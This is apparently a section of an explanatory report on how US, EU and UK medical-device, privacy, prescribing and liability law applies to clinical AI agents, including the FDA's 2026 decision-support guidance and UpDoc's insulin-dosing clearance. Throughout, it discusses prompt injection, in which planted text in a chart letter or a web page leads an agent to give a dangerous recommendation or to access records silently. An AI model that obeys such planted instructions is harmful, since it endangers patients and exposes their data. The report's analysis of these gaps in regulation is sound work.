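As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no law in force specifically for clinical AI agents. Existing rules on medical devices, privacy and medical practice apply, depending on what an agent does and who uses it. Agents that prescribe face the strictest formal rules. In the US, software that only advises clinicians can avoid federal device review, although it is also vulnerable to planted instructions.

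### When software is a medical device in the US

In US law, a medical device is broadly a product, other than a drug, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet this definition. In 2016, Congress excluded several functions from the definition, including administrative support, electronic patient records and some software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients, known as clinical decision support.

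Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
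- it lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions, and it reissued the new version on 29 January. The guidance explains to companies how the FDA intends to apply the law, but it is not binding. The full text appears in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

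The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The 2022 guidance effectively required a list of options, even when only one made medical sense. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

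This is weaker than an exemption. Covington notes that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute, so such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could later enforce the rules. The agency also has not defined "clinically appropriate", so companies must make that judgement first.

The FDA also changed its reasoning about software for urgent decisions, with little practical effect. It now says such software fails the independent-review condition, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the basis for the advice. Software that alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device.

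### The conditions applied to four agents

#### A scribe

An AI scribe that only records a consultation and drafts the note probably falls outside medical device law. Covington reports that the FDA has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative support, but it is unclear how the agency views the full range of these tools.

The rules that apply to an AI scribe can change when it adds medical conclusions. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis, if a clinician reviews and finalises the report. If the same software analyses the scan itself, the FDA will regulate it as a device. A hospital should ask its vendor about each new feature, because an update could turn an exempt scribe into a regulated device.

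#### A clinician's adviser

An adviser that reads the chart and offers a doctor treatment options can meet all four conditions. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that warn about drug interactions or flag low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. In the refill example, software that warned the clinician about lisinopril and spironolactone would probably be exempt.

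The FDA also wants an adviser's recommendations to rest on information from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An agent that takes treatment advice from anywhere on the open web would have trouble meeting that standard. The requirement could reduce exposure to poisoned web pages, but it does not protect against a false letter in the patient's own chart.

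To support independent review, the FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The output should also alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. For example, the refill assistant could flag that the chart contains no recent potassium result.

The weakness is that the condition depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, not on whether they catch its mistakes. The FDA recognises automation bias and says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not require a trial with planted errors. The neurocritical care experiment suggests that advisory software could meet the legal conditions and still be dangerous if an attacker changed its instructions.

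#### A patient-facing adviser

The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers does not qualify. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose from their food intake, blood sugar and planned activity. The FDA regulates this software as a device.

FDA still does not actively regulate some patient-facing software. Booking appointments is administrative, and other FDA policies cover low-risk wellness products and some health apps. FDA's page on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that those policies still apply. But according to Covington, the January guidance did not clarify the regulatory status of health chatbots and symptom checkers.

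The FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI in March 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports. That status gives a company more FDA help during development and review, but does not allow it to sell the product.

#### A prescribing agent

An agent that sends a renewal to the pharmacy without a clinician's review appears to fail two of the conditions. It makes a treatment decision instead of supporting one, and no professional has a chance to review the basis for that decision. If the agent only drafts the renewal for a clinician to sign, the company has a better argument, particularly if renewal at the existing dose is the only appropriate option, which is not the case for the patient who has just started spironolactone.

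Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how its guidance applies to AI-generated prescription renewals. The agency's apparent decision not to intervene in Utah is not a finding that the software is safe or falls outside device law.

### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

UpDoc sells software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In June 2026, it announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods, but the FDA's records describe something narrower.

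The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025, K253281). The clearance letter places UpDoc in the moderate-risk class, and the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, lists it as a drug dose calculator. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, in this case d-Nav, another insulin calculator.

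#### How the product works

A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice, chat or form. One part of the software, the "UpDoc Agent", handles the conversation. The next dose comes from a calculation based on the clinician's settings.

The system limits each dose change to 20% unless the clinician sets another limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

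The clearance letter, its attached summary and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* do not mention a language model, so they do not show which model UpDoc uses or whether the FDA evaluated one. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics noted that earlier news reports linked UpDoc to several models, including GPT-4, but was unsure whether the June announcement concerned the product cleared in December or a newer one.

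This uncertainty helps explain why accounts of the FDA's experience differ. On 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, out of about 1,450 authorised AI devices. The FDA's public records are consistent with that statement, but they are also consistent with UpDoc having a language model in the part that handles conversation.

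#### What could still go wrong

The design is a good example of keeping a model away from the final decision. If a language model runs the conversation, a planted instruction that made it recommend a huge dose would not change the calculation. But the calculation still depends on facts collected during the conversation. Innolitics says the main remaining risk is that the model may not extract the right information or pass it to the right place.

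Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin and says that her blood sugar is 65, which is low, but the software records 165. The calculation might then raise a dose that it should reduce. With the default limit, the new dose could be at most:

20 × 1.2 = 24 units

If similar errors led to three increases in a row, the dose could reach about 35 units:

20 × 1.2³ ≈ 34.6

The clinician's maximum dose might stop the increases sooner. The symptom lock would also help, but only if the software recognised the patient's description as a symptom.

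UpDoc submitted no clinical studies for this clearance. The FDA relied on software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. This may be reasonable for a calculator that closely resembles an existing one. But the public documents contain no results on prompt injection or on how often the product records a wrong number during a conversation.

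The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc make certain changes without a new application. The company can add insulin products and languages, change the maximum configurable dose and revise how the system defines symptoms. Every change must pass all the planned software tests and keep the dose calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The plan's published categories do not include replacing a language model. A company with a similar product would need to decide whether replacing its language model could significantly affect safety and therefore require a new application.

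### Security and reporting duties for devices

Since 2023, section 524B of the federal device law has required makers of internet-connected devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Their applications must also include a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA issued final guidance on device cybersecurity in February 2026.

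These duties would cover an agent that is a device and connects to the internet, but they are awkward to apply to prompt injection. A company can usually fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but prompt injection may have no complete fix, so the company's plan also has to limit the agent's tools and permissions. The statute does not set a maximum attack success rate.

Federal rules also require device makers to tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

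None of these duties applies to decision support software that is exempt from device law. If such software repeatedly missed a dangerous drug interaction, its maker would not have to tell the FDA, and hospitals using it might each discover the problem separately.

### HIPAA's rules for agents and their vendors

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them. A vendor whose agent reads a hospital's charts is a business associate, and so is an AI developer that processes those charts for the vendor. Each needs a contract that limits how it may use the data.

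In the refill example, the clinic needs such a contract with the assistant's vendor, and the vendor needs one with the company that runs the model. If the assistant sends the patient's name to the drug-interaction service, the company that runs the service may need a contract too. Sending only the drug names would usually avoid this. An employee who pastes a patient's record into a personal chatbot account has probably disclosed it to a company that has no such contract.

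For electronic records, the HIPAA Security Rule also requires hospitals and business associates to assess the risks to patient data, control access, give each user a unique identity, verify who is seeking access and have a way to examine activity in their systems. These requirements support giving an agent its own account and logging its tool calls. But the rule is deliberately general, and it does not require a hospital to record which task led to each call or to test whether text in a letter can redirect the agent.

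HIPAA generally presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Silent access is harder to classify because the hospital would first have to decide whether the look-up was permissible, and the minimum necessary rule leaves wide room for access during treatment. HIPAA also makes an exception for some good-faith mistakes by staff, but it is unclear whether that exception could cover an AI agent.

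After discovering a breach, a hospital must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. A business associate must notify the hospital within the same limit. If the Ontario hospital discovered its breach on the day of the meeting, its 85 days would have been too long under this rule. For breaches that affect 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify the US health department within 60 days of discovery. It can report smaller breaches after the end of the year.

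HIPAA usually does not protect what a patient types into a consumer chatbot that has no connection to a healthcare provider or insurer. Federal Trade Commission rules on health apps may apply instead. The same information given to the same model could therefore have different legal protection depending on whether the patient's clinic supplied the chatbot.

### What the states control

The FDA decides whether a company may sell software as a medical device. States license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and decide who may practise medicine. A prescribing agent can need permission from both, because neither FDA clearance nor a state waiver can substitute for the other.

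Federal drug law connects the two systems because it requires pharmacies to have a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe. This is one reason the named prescriber matters in Utah. Without a doctor's name on the renewal, the state would have to treat the software as a practitioner, which most state licensing laws do not provide for.

State rules differ. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025. A company that offers one agent nationwide may therefore have to give it different permissions in different states.

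### Who is liable for harm?

Suppose the clinician signs the lisinopril renewal without noticing the new spironolactone, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm. The patient could sue the clinician for failing to take reasonable care, and the clinic as the clinician's employer or for choosing and supervising the assistant badly. She could also claim that the vendor sold a defective product. She could not sue the assistant, because the law does not treat it as a person.

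The claim against the clinician would follow familiar malpractice law. The vendor would probably argue that the clinician had the final decision and should have checked the chart. The patient could reply that the vendor knew busy clinicians often accept a computer's advice. Published experiments on automation bias would help her, because they make such mistakes easier to foresee.

FDA clearance through the 510(k) route, which UpDoc has, would probably not protect a vendor from this kind of lawsuit. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device cleared this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims for devices approved through the FDA's stricter premarket approval process.

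Courts have not settled how product liability applies to AI agents. Some have treated software as a service rather than a product, which can make a claim harder to win. No published US decision appears to have resolved who is responsible when a clinical agent built on a language model injures a patient.

If someone planted the instruction maliciously, a clinic or vendor might blame that person, but courts often hold a company responsible for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime. Prompt injection is now well documented, so it would be difficult to call it unforeseeable. It would be harder to decide which precautions were reasonable, since no filter stops every attack.

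Patients generally cannot sue under HIPAA, though they may have privacy claims under state law. Contracts also determine who finally pays. A vendor's terms might require the clinic to cover the vendor's losses, and a small clinic may have little power to negotiate them. Under any contract, a clinic without logs will struggle to prove what its agent read and did.

European patients should soon have a clearer route to compensation. A 2024 EU directive makes developers liable for defective software, including AI, without requiring proof that they were careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

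### The European Union

EU device law covers more advisory software than US law does. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. The regulation has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that advises clinicians and falls outside FDA regulation could therefore still need this assessment before a company can sell it in Germany or France.

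The AI Act adds a second set of duties. If a device uses AI and must be assessed by a notified body, the Act generally classes it as high-risk. Its developer must then manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the system from attack. The security requirements specifically cover poisoned training data and inputs meant to cause mistakes. Hospitals' duties will include assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

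Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union postponed them in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The table combines the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, with White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

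| Date | What applies | Effect on clinical agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI | Hospitals must support AI training for staff who use agents |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Covers the companies whose models power many agents |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency | Developers must make sure patients know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
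| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August | Vendors of older systems have lost their extra time |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses | Includes AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Includes most AI that is a medical device |

The amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened the training duty. Organisations must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

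The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which is one of the routes by which AI can be classed as high-risk. The definition now excludes functions that only assist users, automate work or improve efficiency. This should help a company that sells a booking assistant, but it does little for one that sells an AI treatment adviser that is itself a medical device, because the adviser can be high-risk without being a component of another product.

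The two laws may also overlap less in future, because the European Commission can now limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. That could spare device makers from proving the same thing twice. Limiting these duties would weaken security only if the Commission accepted general software requirements as equal to the AI Act's specific protection against manipulated inputs.

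Companies also lack most of the standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliament's timeline lists one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, which appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, and until they are published, developers can't use them to gain the legal presumption that their products comply.

Patients have some protection before 2028 because device law already requires information security, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health. EU privacy law requires hospitals to report most personal data breaches to the data protection authority within 72 hours.

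### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a medical device under rules from 2002. Stricter monitoring rules took effect in June 2025, and manufacturers now generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. As in the EU, software that helps a doctor choose a treatment can be a medical device even if the doctor makes the decision.

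The UK also takes a firmer position on scribes than the US. In April 2025, NHS England advised that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, while a tool that only transcribes speech is less likely to be one.

Two NHS standards apply to health software in England, whether or not it is a medical device. The supplier must meet DCB0129, and the organisation that uses the software must meet DCB0160. Each must appoint a qualified clinician to oversee safety, keep a log of possible hazards and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable.

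This comes closer than the US rules to assurance for a stated use. A GP practice using a refill assistant would have to consider its own letters, staff and permissions, as well as the vendor's tests. But both standards predate AI agents and contain no specific test for prompt injection. A weak safety case could omit that risk, especially if the responsible clinician had no security specialist to consult.

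The MHRA's AI Airlock lets companies and regulators study difficult AI products together under supervision. It began in 2024, and the early products in it included software built on language models. The programme helps the MHRA learn what evidence to request. Taking part is not approval, so a hospital should not treat it as proof of safety.

### Proposals that could change the rules

The FDA may follow its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI with draft guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to write the draft in the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The agency also plans to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use.

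Neither document would be binding. The FDA took almost five years to finish its first guidance on clinical decision support, from the draft in December 2017 to the final version in September 2022.

Congress has also asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bill introduced in the House in January 2025 would let AI qualify as a prescriber if both the state and the FDA authorised it. The bill would settle who can be named as the prescriber, but not who is liable if the prescription is wrong.

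The US health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. It would require encryption and multi-factor authentication in most cases, an inventory of technology that handles patient data, vulnerability scans every six months and penetration testing every year. The inventory could help hospitals find unapproved agents. The existing rule applies until a replacement takes effect, so hospitals should check the proposal's status before planning around it.

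The European Commission proposed a revision of medical device law in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal but amended it. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Commission's original text would have moved medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. If that change survives, the August 2028 date could matter much less for clinical agents.

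In September 2025, the UK set up a national commission to advise the MHRA on regulating AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* shows that US and UK regulators were still developing their approaches in October 2026. Australia is planning an AI safety law. For now, its medical device law covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment.

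### Rules and gaps by type of agent

The first four rows cover the United States. The privacy duties assume that a hospital or clinic supplies the agent.

| Agent | Main rule now | Evidence required | Reporting duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only drafts notes | HIPAA; probably outside device law | An assessment of risks to patient data | Privacy breaches: patients within 60 days | No required test of the notes' accuracy |
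| Clinician's adviser | Exempt from device law if it meets all four conditions; HIPAA | The company's own case that it qualifies, and a data risk assessment | Privacy breaches, but no device reports if exempt | No outside check on attacks or on whether clinicians catch errors |
| Patient-facing adviser | Device law if it gives treatment advice, with exceptions for some low-risk software; HIPAA | Depends on risk; often equivalence to an existing device, plus security evidence | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA; privacy breaches | Unclear treatment of many health chatbots |
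| Prescribing agent | Device law appears to apply if it acts alone; state prescribing law; HIPAA | FDA evidence if the agency enforces the law; otherwise the state's terms | As for a patient-facing adviser, plus any state terms | The FDA has not explained how it treats AI renewals |
| Treatment adviser or prescribing agent in the EU | Medical Device Regulation now; high-risk AI duties from August 2028 | Clinical evaluation and usually a notified body's assessment | Serious incidents within 15 days, sooner for deaths; most data breaches within 72 hours | Specific duties on manipulated inputs are not yet in force |
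| Treatment adviser or prescribing agent in the NHS in England | UK device rules and two NHS safety standards | Device evidence, a hazard log and safety cases from supplier and user | Serious device incidents, generally within 15 days | No specific test for prompt injection |
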